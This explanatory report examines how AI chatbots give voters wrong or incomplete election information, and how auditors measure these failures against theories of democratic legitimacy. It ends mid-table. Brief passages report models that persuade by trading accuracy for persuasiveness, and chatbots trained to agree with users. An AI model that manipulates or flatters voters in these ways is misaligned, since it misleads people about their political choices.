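# Governance Failures of Frontier AI Systems in Elections: How to Measure Them and What They Mean for Democratic Legitimacy

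## What a governance failure in an election is

Frontier AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are products built on the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each combines a model with other components, usually a search tool, standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), and filters on inputs and outputs. Voters ask these systems how to register, when to vote and sometimes whom to vote for, while campaigns and foreign operators use them to make and spread political material. When something goes wrong, the cause may be the technology alone, or something that a company or a public authority failed to do.

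A case from the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties in defining a governance failure. Researchers at Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania. The chatbot gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail-in ballot, according to an AFP report carried by Arab News. The real deadline was a week earlier. A voter who trusted the answer and applied on 30 October would not have received a ballot, and a voter too ill to reach a polling place would have been unable to vote. The chatbot may have given the deadline for returning completed mail ballots instead, since Pennsylvania's counties stop accepting them on election day.

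### Who answers for a wrong date

The model generates text from patterns in training data that ends at a certain date, but deadlines change with every election. Anthropic's trust and safety lead acknowledged in ABC News' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) that the company did not retrain its model often enough to give it current information about particular elections.

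Developers therefore let the model search the web before it answers. The search may return a page from the last election or a forum thread, or the model may misread the right page. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US pro-democracy organisation States United, counted 3,481 links that ChatGPT and Google's AI search gave in reply to voters' questions. State and local government sites made up 41.5 percent of them, and Wikipedia 12.3 percent.

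The model and the search tool operate inside a product. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) explains that two services running the same model can behave differently because their filters and supporting software differ. A product can also decline a question or send the voter to an official site. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2 percent of its answers about polling places, but in only 33.6 percent of its answers to other questions. ChatGPT can therefore already refer voters to the official site, and nothing technical limits those referrals to questions about polling places.

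The developer's policy sets out how the product should behave. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, via KJZZ, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published election policies in the months before the midterms. Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, published none, and Meta's policy left out its own chatbot. Publishing a policy does not guarantee that the product will follow it. Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI promised to direct people with procedural questions to CanIVote.org, a site of official voting information, but *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote* (CBS News) found that the banner meant to do this did not always appear.

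Regulators are last in the chain. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* endorses two federal bills. One would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The other would have the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that supports election offices, issue voluntary guidelines on AI. As OpenAI describes them, neither bill would require a company to give correct ballot deadlines.

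### The working definition

A governance failure is a harm that a developer, deployer or regulator had both the duty and the means to prevent, detect, disclose or correct, but did not. A deployer is whoever puts a model into a product and offers that product to the public. This definition is the report's own and has no legal standing. A governance failure differs from a model error, which is an output that is false or that misleads by omission.

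Under this definition, the Pennsylvania error was fairly clearly preventable. The deadline was public and fixed well in advance, so Google could have checked it or sent users to the state's site. Google also accepts some duty here, since it told AFP that it was "focused on helping voters find reliable information". The rest is less certain because AFP did not report whether Google's own tests had caught the mistake, how often Gemini repeated it, or when Google corrected it. The question also came from researchers, not a voter, so the case is evidence of harm only if we assume that voters who asked the same question got the same answer.

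The source of the duty is debatable, but it makes more sense to tie it to a company's decision to answer voters' questions than to its published promises. If the duty rested on promises, companies that promised nothing would owe nothing, and publishing a policy would be a mistake. But a company can escape a duty tied to answering by having its product refuse. In 2024, Copilot and Gemini gave CBS News no answer to the questions that ChatGPT sometimes got wrong. A refusal misleads nobody, but a voter who asked about a deadline still doesn't have it unless the product refers them to someone who does.

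An error is stronger evidence of a governance failure when it is frequent, when the correct answer was easy to obtain, and when the developer had already heard about the problem. The standard cannot be perfection, because language models have some randomness in their outputs and no developer can rule out every false sentence.

### Four failure modes

Governance failures in elections take four main forms: false or missing information, manipulation, misuse by campaigns or foreign operators, and concentration of influence.

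Missing information is harder for a voter to notice than false information, such as the Pennsylvania deadline, because every statement in the answer may be true. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor in three states, 88.9 percent of the answers left out at least one declared candidate. Much of this came from Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and filing was still open.

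Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. Persuasion is broader and includes fair argument. Metaxa and Engler describe a project that tested nineteen language models on more than 700 political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the training and prompting that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer that tuned a product this way, knowing the effect on accuracy, would be persuading people partly with falsehoods. The experiment shows that this trade-off exists, but not that any company has made it in a product for voters.

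Misuse starts with someone outside the company. In late October 2026 a video clip circulated, probably altered with AI, of a supposed former student making an unfounded accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. It had the marks of a Russian disinformation campaign, AFP reported in Arab News. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked about the claim, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it. Microsoft replied that little reliable information had existed at the time, and when AFP tested the tools later, they cited professional fact-checkers. The companies did have weaker means of preventing the failure than in Pennsylvania, since no official page could have settled the matter on the first day, but they could still have had their products say that the claim was unverified. Domestic campaigns now exploit the same weakness lawfully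 by writing web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat, a practice known as generative engine optimisation.

Influence is concentrated when a few companies or people can shape what a large share of voters read. Around 2 February 2026, midway through States United's data collection, Google's AI search began to answer many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. Before the change, 55.6 percent of its summaries mentioned an official state election site; the lists had no text that could mention one. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still received summaries. Whether the change hurt voters is debatable, since the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. The reason for it is also unclear. When States United asked Google's AI, the answer included accuracy and revenue, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its maker's motives. The episode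 does show that one company can, without notice to voters, change how the country's most-used search engine answers questions about voting.

### How many voters ask

How much this matters depends on how many people use AI for election information, and published figures range from 8 percent to about 40 percent. Two come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers chatbot use in general, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers use for election information. AFP reported a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan group, and Metaxa and Engler cite several polls. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters.

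| Source | Date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, published in June | US adults: use AI chatbots, for any purpose | about half |
| Van Green | October 2026 | US adults: use chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| National Conference on Citizenship, in Arab News | 2026 | Americans: have used AI tools to search for election information | two in five |
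| Poll in Metaxa and Engler | Week before the 2024 UK election | Eligible UK voters: used chatbots for election information | 13% |
| Poll in Metaxa and Engler | February 2026 | US voters: very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | 39% |
| Poll in Metaxa and Engler | March 2026 | Americans: have used AI to understand politics, at least rarely | 39% |
| Poll in Metaxa and Engler | March 2026 | Americans: use AI to get news, at least occasionally | 46% |
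| Caucus AI | May 2026 | Registered voters: plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |

The estimates differ mostly because the questions are worded differently. Van Green's 8 percent is for one kind of tool in one election. The two in five figure is for "AI tools", which respondents may take to include the summaries above ordinary search results, and AFP reports it without naming a particular election. Some pollsters ask what people have done and others ask what they expect to do, and a respondent who answers "somewhat likely" hasn't committed to doing anything.

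The answer options also matter. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) found that 2 percent of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely. A headline could therefore report 9 percent or 25 percent, depending on whether "rarely" is counted.

Secondhand reports of survey results also introduce errors. KJZZ reports that about 42 percent of chatbot users search for information with chatbots, while States United reports that about four in ten of all adults do. States United appears to be right, because Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) gives 45 percent of men and 39 percent of women, and only the work tasks item in that list has a note limiting it to a subgroup.

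The best of these figures for deliberate chatbot use in the midterms is 8 percent, because it comes from a question about that election asked in the last weeks before it. That is still about twenty million adults. Many more will have seen an AI answer without looking for one, since 60 percent of US adults say they read the AI summaries in their search results. The surveys in the table don't measure how many of those summaries were about an election.

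### What a measurement needs

One wrong answer shows that a system can fail, but not how often it does. To measure a failure rate, researchers need a set of questions, a verified correct answer to each (the ground truth), a grader who compares the system's answers with the correct ones, and a threshold for what counts as failure. They also need to ask each question more than once, because the answers can vary. When CBS News asked ChatGPT for North Carolina's mail-ballot deadline on three devices, it answered correctly on two and incorrectly on the third.

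Each part can change the result. States United asked about registration, polling places, election dates, mail voting, candidates and the counting of results, and used official state sites as its ground truth. That works well for deadlines, but there is no comparable source for checking whether a policy is fair. Graders may be people or other AI models. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that, for an earlier round of tests, the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. The judges and experts still disagreed on about one judgement in seven, a sizeable share given that the judges find errors in about 30 percent of answers.

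The threshold for counting an answer as an error may matter most. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots in October 2026. KJZZ reports that 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9 percent contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. States United's second round found no factual errors, though the same answers often left out candidates. A reader who sees only "error rate" cannot tell which of these a study counted. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method for the autumn study behind the Pennsylvania example.

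Researchers must also choose how to reach the system. They can type questions into the app or website that voters use, or send them from their own software through the developer's application programming interface (API). The API makes it easy to ask the same question thousands of times and to repeat the test later. But it may bypass the system prompt, filters, search tool or stored personal details that shape an answer in the app.

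The difference between testing a chatbot and testing its underlying model is sometimes large. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, collected answers directly from the Copilot chatbot and saw it block about 35 percent of election questions in August and about 80 percent later. A test of the underlying model alone could have missed that change. At other times the difference may be slight. Anthropic objected to IFPG's results for Claude, saying that part of the testing ran through the API, where some safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that the API and the web version had produced similar results when compared, though only in an internal test.

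An API test can show what a model will produce for a campaign or company that builds its own tool on it, but a claim that a developer failed the users of its app needs evidence from the app. AFP did not say whether Forum AI used the app or the API in Pennsylvania, so the wrong deadline may have come from the Gemini app voters use on their phones or from the model without some of the protections Google adds to it.

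## How AI failures could weaken the legitimacy of an election

An election gives the winners power over everyone, including those who voted against them. If the election is legitimate, the losing side has good reason to treat the result as binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) describes legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and their decisions, including those about candidates for office.

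An election's normative legitimacy depends on whether it deserves acceptance, which is a matter for moral argument, while its perceived legitimacy depends on whether citizens accept it, which surveys can measure. Song notes in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that public attitudes also matter morally, because a regime without wide support is prone to deadlock, instability and possibly violence.

An election's legitimacy depends both on whether it was fair and on whether the public believes it was, and the two don't always match. Half a country may refuse to believe an honest count, and voters may trust a rigged election if they never learn of the rigging. AI failures, real or rumoured, can cause either mismatch. If a popular chatbot favours one candidate and nobody notices, the election becomes less fair but public confidence doesn't change. A false rumour of such favouritism lowers confidence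 even though the election was fair.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that philosophers disagree about whether a fair procedure is enough to make a democratic decision legitimate. An election might bind people because the procedure was fair, because voters could judge for themselves, or because it keeps citizens free from arbitrary power. The most serious AI failure is different under each of these accounts.

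### Fair procedure

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) imagines an association whose members want a constitution. They regard one another as equally qualified to take part in decisions, so they refuse to leave those decisions to the ablest and best informed among them. Dahl sets out five criteria that a procedure must meet to treat the members as equals. One is voting equality, which requires that every member have an equal and effective opportunity to vote and that all votes be counted equally.

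A wrong voting deadline is a problem of legitimacy because, for Dahl, citizens must have an effective opportunity to vote, not just a right on paper. A Pennsylvania voter who trusts Gemini's wrong date and is too ill to reach a polling place has the same legal right as everyone else but no effective opportunity to use it, even if her candidate wins easily.

The state in this example published the correct date, and its election officials did nothing unfair. Neighbours also give each other wrong dates, but a chatbot can repeat an error to thousands of people rather than one household. If it gives the correct date for Ohio but the wrong one for Pennsylvania, voters who took the same care have unequal chances of casting a ballot.

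Answers that leave out candidates are a problem under a second criterion, effective participation, which requires that members have equal opportunities to make their views known to the other members. Most of the ChatGPT answers that States United collected about candidates for governor left out at least one candidate. An omitted candidate had less chance than the others of reaching a voter who relied on such an answer.

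Dahl concedes that no state has ever fully met his criteria. Fairness is therefore a matter of degree, and a few wrong deadlines make an election somewhat less fair without voiding its result.

### Voters' capacity to judge

Dahl's third criterion, enlightened understanding, requires that each member have equal and effective opportunities, within reasonable limits of time, to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences. The criterion supports political equality because people are equally qualified to decide only if they have had a proper chance to learn. Dahl also includes access to independent sources of information among the rights that a large democracy must give its residents.

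In *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, Coeckelbergh (2022) focuses on how voters form their beliefs. He uses "epistemic agency" to mean people's control over forming and revising what they believe. Someone brainwashed by a regime can still vote, but the vote does not express their own judgement. Coeckelbergh wrote about search engines, recommendation algorithms and faked videos before chatbots became common, but his argument also applies to chatbots.

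An AI system can damage a voter's judgement without saying anything false. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot to compare two candidates on tax. The answer gives three true points in favour of the first candidate and three true points against the second, but leaves out equally important points against the first and in favour of the second. A fact-checker checking each statement would find no error. The voter cannot see what is missing, so they form a preference and have no reason to revisit it.

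Coeckelbergh adapts a thought experiment that Bondy devised for a debate about whether people choose their beliefs. Claire, who was raised to believe that white people are superior, learns that science does not support this. In Coeckelbergh's version, she also sees AI-supplied statistics that show a true correlation between skin colour and success in her society but don't explain its causes. Nobody forces her to keep the belief, but the statistics make it harder to give up.

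No AI system can include every fact about a candidate, so selecting facts cannot by itself count as a failure. A slanted answer becomes manipulation if the developer or a customer chose the slant to win votes and hid that purpose. An unintended slant from the training data still narrows what the voter can learn, but the developer has failed only if it could have found and corrected the problem.

Even a chatbot that understood tax policy better than its users would have no authority to make up their minds for them. Its developer might reply that it steers people towards better choices. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises the philosopher David Estlund's answer to such arguments, which is that inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge commits the "expert/boss fallacy".

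### Freedom from arbitrary power

The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the Roman idea of freedom. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that a Roman slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because the slave still depended on the master's will. Pettit calls this dependence domination. Under his best-known definition, quoted in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices open to the other. A party can therefore dominate another without ever interfering.

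Pettit's theory concerns relations between people and between citizens and states, but it can be extended to companies whose products answer voters' questions. Such a company can change how its product describes candidates without telling anyone. Voters cannot vote on the change and usually cannot detect it. If no court, regulator or competitor can make the company reverse it, people who rely on the product depend on the company's goodwill. A published election policy does not remove this dependence, because the company can drop a policy it adopted voluntarily. As Rost restates Pettit's view, people need effective ways to contest the power over them.

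*Does a Mugger Dominate?* identifies a weakness in the definition of domination. If the ability to interfere is enough, the definition counts far too many people as dominators, including any stranger who could rob you on a dark street and anyone with a website who could mislead you about an election. Limiting it to people who actually interfere would avoid this problem, but the definition would then fail to capture what was wrong with slavery under a kind master.

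Pettit's account gives a reason to worry about unchecked control even when every answer is fair. That reason is stronger when voters depend heavily on a product, can't easily leave it, and have only a few companies to rely on. A person who opens a chatbot can open another one or go to the state's website. A summary at the top of the country's main search engine is harder to avoid, and Google replaced many of its election summaries with lists of links in February 2026 without telling voters.

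Unused power is also hard to count as a governance failure, because the definition requires a harm and a company that never abuses its control may have harmed nobody. If there is a failure here, it is mainly the fault of regulators who could have created an outside check and did not.

### Institutions as a loop

The three accounts start from the individual voter, while *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) starts from institutions. It treats government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions by voting, petitioning, protesting or going to court. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies turn these into decisions. In the feedback stage, institutions explain their decisions so that citizens can contest them and decide what to do next,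 including how to vote.

The loop works only if each stage affects the next. A well-run election can still achieve little if officials ignore the result or if voters cannot find out what the last government did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI can weaken these links even when each output is harmless, because the damage comes from the combined effect of millions of outputs.

They describe seven ways this could happen. Three mainly concern public administration. In "congested bureaucracy", agencies receive more AI-written submissions than their staff can read. In "unauditable authority", nobody can check the reasons for decisions that officials or companies make with AI. In "normative centralization", governments buy AI systems that reflect the developer's values. Congested bureaucracy can affect election offices too. After the 2020 US election, activists without advanced AI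 sent local offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections.

The other four bear more directly on elections.

**Belief homogenization** means that people who rely on a few similar models come to discuss politics in the same terms. Developers train models to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe, which also narrows the range of ideas in those answers. Voters, journalists and campaign staff use these models to summarise issues and draft arguments. If most models describe housing costs as a problem of planning rules, for instance, voters may hear less about wages or interest rates. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are concerned about which issues get attention and which solutions seem reasonable, though they do not claim that everyone will adopt one ideology. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in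 which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved towards its position. They concede that developers have a commercial incentive to build models with original ideas, but expect this incentive to be weak in everyday conversation.

**Belief reinforcement** can happen at the same time, because people may use the same vocabulary while their convictions diverge. A chatbot learns a user's views, adapts to them and, if it has long-term memory, builds on them in later conversations. Training that rewards user satisfaction encourages the chatbot to agree. The draft cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 as a sign that this tendency exists and that developers can partly correct it.

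The problem becomes a social one only under three conditions. First, chatbots must replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement. This is far from certain, since only 8 percent of US adults report using chatbots for information on the midterms. Second, chatbots that remember users and personalise their answers must become common. Third, companies must gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. A chatbot could also explain opposing arguments in terms that a user finds persuasive, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge.

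An **epistemic flood** occurs because AI makes it cheap to produce plausible text, audio and video, while checking them remains slow. To correct a false claim, someone has to find its many versions, trace their origin, write a reply and get it to the people who saw the claim. In January 2024, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters before the state's primary. The calls cost very little to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states. Training a model to refuse to imitate politicians solves only part of the problem, because a large volume of accurate material also takes time to check. Delays matter more during an election because a correction that arrives after polling day is too late to help anyone decide how to vote.

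**Power concentration** is the broadest of the four and the hardest to test. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that governments answer to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. They compare AI to oil revenue, which tends to make states less accountable because they depend less on taxing their people. If AI systems replaced much human work, governments might depend less on citizens and more on the companies that supply the systems. Elections could still be counted accurately, but the winners would have less reason to do what voters wanted.

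The draft says that all seven problems are already visible to varying degrees. Its evidence for power concentration is mostly historical analogy and long-term economic trends, which cannot show that any recent election became less binding. The evidence for belief homogenization and reinforcement is more direct, but it comes largely from studies of models and individual users, which do not show how a whole electorate changed.

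Responsibility is also harder to assign for problems such as a narrower public debate. When an AI system gives voters a wrong deadline, its developer can be identified, but a narrower debate may result from thousands of reasonable decisions by several companies. No single firm could have prevented it, so whether it counts as a governance failure depends more on what regulators could have done. An audit that scores answers one at a time would probably miss it too.

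### Does it matter if the winner stays the same?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that an election exists to choose a winner, so AI errors weaken its legitimacy only if they change the result. If those errors deprived a candidate of 2,000 votes and she lost by 200,000, the right person still took office. This argument has merit because every election has some errors, and none would be legitimate if a single error were enough to invalidate it.

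But voting also gives each citizen an equal part in the decision. An official who turns away a qualified voter wrongs that voter even in a landslide that her vote could not have changed. On Pettit's account the margin matters even less, because he objects to the power to interfere, whatever its effect on the count.

The objection also has a practical problem. The developer has to correct a wrong deadline before the vote, when nobody knows the margin. The ballot is secret, so investigators may never learn how the people who missed the deadline would have voted. A US ballot also includes local contests, which may be decided by a number of lost votes that would be trivial in a Senate race.

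The objection is much stronger as a guide to remedies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates the misuse of AI in an election from the initial harm, such as voters holding false beliefs, and from later impacts such as disenfranchisement and political instability. It suggests transparent investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election. Annulling a result, as Romania's Constitutional Court did in December 2024, discards the votes of people who were not misled, so it makes sense to first require evidence that the failure could have changed the outcome. A company should correct its chatbot on much weaker evidence.

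### Is any of this new?

Newspapers have printed falsehoods about candidates for centuries, parties have always presented facts selectively, and advertisers have long exploited emotion. Coeckelbergh accepts that sensational and one-sided reporting weakened epistemic agency before AI, and that people in small communities lived in bubbles of shared opinion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that media usually reinforce beliefs rather than change them, and that fears about online filter bubbles were overstated. If elections were legitimate despite this, AI would have to add to these problems to make elections less legitimate.

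The privacy of chatbot answers is the most plausible reason that AI failures could weaken an election's legitimacy. When a newspaper prints a slanted story, its rivals can read it and attack it. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that there is no common forum where others could notice a bias across many such answers. The voter may not know that someone with different views received a different answer to the same question.

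A chatbot's answers to voters are harder to check than a campaign leaflet. A rival campaign that gets hold of a leaflet can be fairly sure that other households received the same text. Researchers can make a chatbot's behaviour public by asking it the same questions repeatedly, as States United did, but they get only a sample of its answers. That sample may not include the answer the system would give to a user whose history it has stored. Some of this difficulty predates chatbots, because canvassers have always spoken to people in private and campaigns have long sent targeted letters and online adverts.

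Society may also adapt to AI, as it did to the printing press and the internet. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI may leave only years for an adjustment that used to take decades, and that it may weaken the institutions that have to make it. This is a forecast, and we can't confirm or reject it from the history of earlier media. The defensible claim is that AI adds to an old problem and makes one part of it, detecting slanted information, considerably harder.

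### Measuring perceived legitimacy

Researchers can measure whether citizens accept a result more easily than whether they should. Pollsters usually ask people before an election how confident they are that officials will count the votes accurately, then repeat the question afterward. Asking the same people both times is best, because a second sample might differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the election.

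Average confidence in the count can hide a large split between the winner's and the loser's supporters. Suppose two candidates have equally many supporters, and 70 percent of each group expect an accurate count. After the election, 85 percent of the winner's supporters and 50 percent of the loser's believe the count was accurate. Average confidence has fallen by only 2.5 points, but a gap of 35 points has opened between the two groups. The answers from the loser's supporters matter most for legitimacy, because these voters must accept a government they voted against.

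Voters on the losing side commonly have less confidence in an election than those on the winning side, even without any AI failure, because people find it easier to trust an election that their side won. Most of Donald Trump's voters doubted the result of the 2020 US election, but most were confident in the result after he won in 2024. A fall in confidence after an AI scandal is therefore weak evidence that the scandal caused it. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a claim about effects on democracy needs a specified intervention, an outcome, a comparison and defensible assumptions linking them.

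An experiment can test whether news of AI interference affects trust in an election. Researchers divide people into groups at random, give one group a report of AI interference and another an unrelated text, and ask everyone how far they trust the election. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their trust differs by more than chance would produce, that is evidence that the report changed people's answers. The experiment cannot measure the damage from interference that nobody discovers, because that interference doesn't change how legitimate people think the election is.

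A third group could receive only a general warning that AI fakes may circulate, to test whether the warning itself does harm. Coeckelbergh argues that once people know any video might be fake, they begin to distrust their own ability to tell true from false, even when the video is real. If he is right, election officials who warn the public about AI could lower trust in an honest election. His argument is conceptual and untested, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also infer a loss of trust from cases without measuring it, so neither work shows how much a warning would lower trust.

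A good test of a warning would show people real and fake material and record how far they believe each. The warning has helped voters if it reduces belief only in the fakes. If it reduces belief in genuine footage and official announcements by as much, it has made voters more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake. Researchers would also need to ask again weeks later, because an answer given minutes after reading an alarming text may be a poor predictor of whether a person will accept the result on election night.

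## Audits of what chatbots tell voters

A wrong voting deadline does more damage when more voters receive it, so it matters how often chatbots make such mistakes. Auditors estimate this from outside the system by asking it controlled questions and scoring the answers. At least five organisations audited election answers in 2026, and their headline failure rates range from zero to 90 percent, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

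In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects brought together more than 40 election officials, researchers and journalists for an early test of five models. The group asked each model 26 common voting questions and judged 51 percent of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful, according to Quartz's *AI chatbots are nowhere near ready for this year's elections*. Meta's Llama 2, for example, told Californians that they could vote by text message, which no US state allows. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these rates do not describe current products.

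### Questions about how to vote

The most detailed of the 2026 audits is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In June, the researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each of ten states, they wrote fifteen practical questions, such as whether a voter can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 400 answers per model and 2,400 in all.

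Before grading, they wrote a full answer to each practical question from official state and local sites, and checked it against recent court cases and new laws. An AI model flagged possible errors and omissions in the chatbot answers, and seven analysts then graded each one by hand. Of the answers in English, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were wrong in some other way.

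GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 84 percent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent. Each score is based on 150 answers, so chance alone could move the lower scores by about 8 points either way. Chance could therefore explain the order of the bottom four, as well as GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini.

Many errors involved rules that had recently changed. Arizona gives voters time after the election to fix a mail ballot whose signature officials cannot verify. For 2026 the limit is five calendar days, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. A voter who relied on the old rule would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November instead of Sunday 8 November.

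No model scored above 70 percent in Arizona, and only 23 points separated the best from the worst. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30 to 83 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information was hard for any model to find in Arizona, while in Ohio some models were better than others. The difference affects who is responsible. If Arizona's new deadline was hard to find online, state officials may share the blame for the error. In Ohio, one model answered most questions properly, which suggests that the developer of the weakest model could have done better.

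The wording of a question also affected the answers. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but a ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 answers mentioned it. An audit that asks directly about known problems may therefore overstate how helpful a chatbot is to a voter who doesn't know what to ask.

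Spanish speakers got worse answers than English speakers. Only 55 percent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, and 18 percent were outdated or wrong, compared with 12 percent in English. Most of the gap came from omissions, such as a missing deadline or an incomplete list of accepted identity documents. By Dahl's standard of an equal and effective opportunity to vote, this gap is unfair even if nobody intended it. Part of the cause may be that models sometimes answered without citing a source, probably because they had not searched the web. Only a third of the answers without sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than a tenth were.

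The models did much better on the leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. An AI model graded these answers, and analysts checked a 5 percent sample. Journalists had already debunked many of the claims, so the result may not hold for new or local rumours.

States United asked simpler questions of two products that voters commonly use, the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In September and October 2025, it collected 497 answers about how to register and when the primary and general elections were. It found factual errors in 6.9 percent of Google's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers to a wider set of questions in three states and found no errors.

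The 2026 answers still left out candidates. ChatGPT's lists for governor were the worst, but 35.7 percent of its lists for attorney general and 44.4 percent of Google's written lists for governor were also incomplete. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, States United's Thania Sanchez explains that a chatbot may name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, so the voter thinks only two people are running. Answers about candidates almost never linked to the state election site, where the voter could have found the full list.

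### Questions about candidates and issues

IFPG's October 2026 audit covered a wider range of questions, including likely winners, candidates' policies, controversies and voting rules. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and three Google products: Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. KJZZ reports that 5.1 percent of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

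Errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. On voting rules, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If IFPG asked every product the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent, given the overall rate of 13.9 percent. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular product. KJZZ doesn't report how many answers the rates are based on, so it's hard to say how precise they are.

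Forum AI's spring audit was much larger. The company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers on subjects including politics, health care and foreign affairs. Its AI judges graded the answers for accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and nearly 52 percent of Grok's did, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

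Many of these errors were not about how to vote. In one answer, Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva about campaign strategy to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

In the autumn, Forum AI tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of election answers. Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* adds that the models made more mistakes about voting logistics than about candidates and misquoted candidates, officials and observers hundreds of times. Forum AI had doubled the number of models it tested and may have changed the questions, so the rise from 36 to almost 40 percent doesn't show that chatbots got worse.

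The British think tank Demos ran its audit, *Electoral Hallucinations*, on 27 March 2026, before the Scottish Parliament election in May. It put 75 questions about three real constituencies to each of five services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. Factual errors appeared in 34.1 percent of the answers. They included a wrong election date, wrong advice about voter ID, a candidate who did not exist and an invented expenses scandal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.

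In *A Scottish Post*, Robinson reports that Replika had the highest error rate, 56.4 percent. The average for the other four services is lower, at about 28.5 percent. Including Replika makes sense in a study of everything voters might consult, but not in an estimate for frontier AI systems, because it is designed for companionship.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the headline figures in order.

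| Audit | Date of testing or report | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | Any false factual claim | 0% |
| IFPG, in KJZZ | October 2026 | Clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |
| IFPG, in KJZZ | October 2026 | Error that could mislead a voter, voting logistics | 5.9% |
| States United | September–October 2025 | Any false factual claim | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
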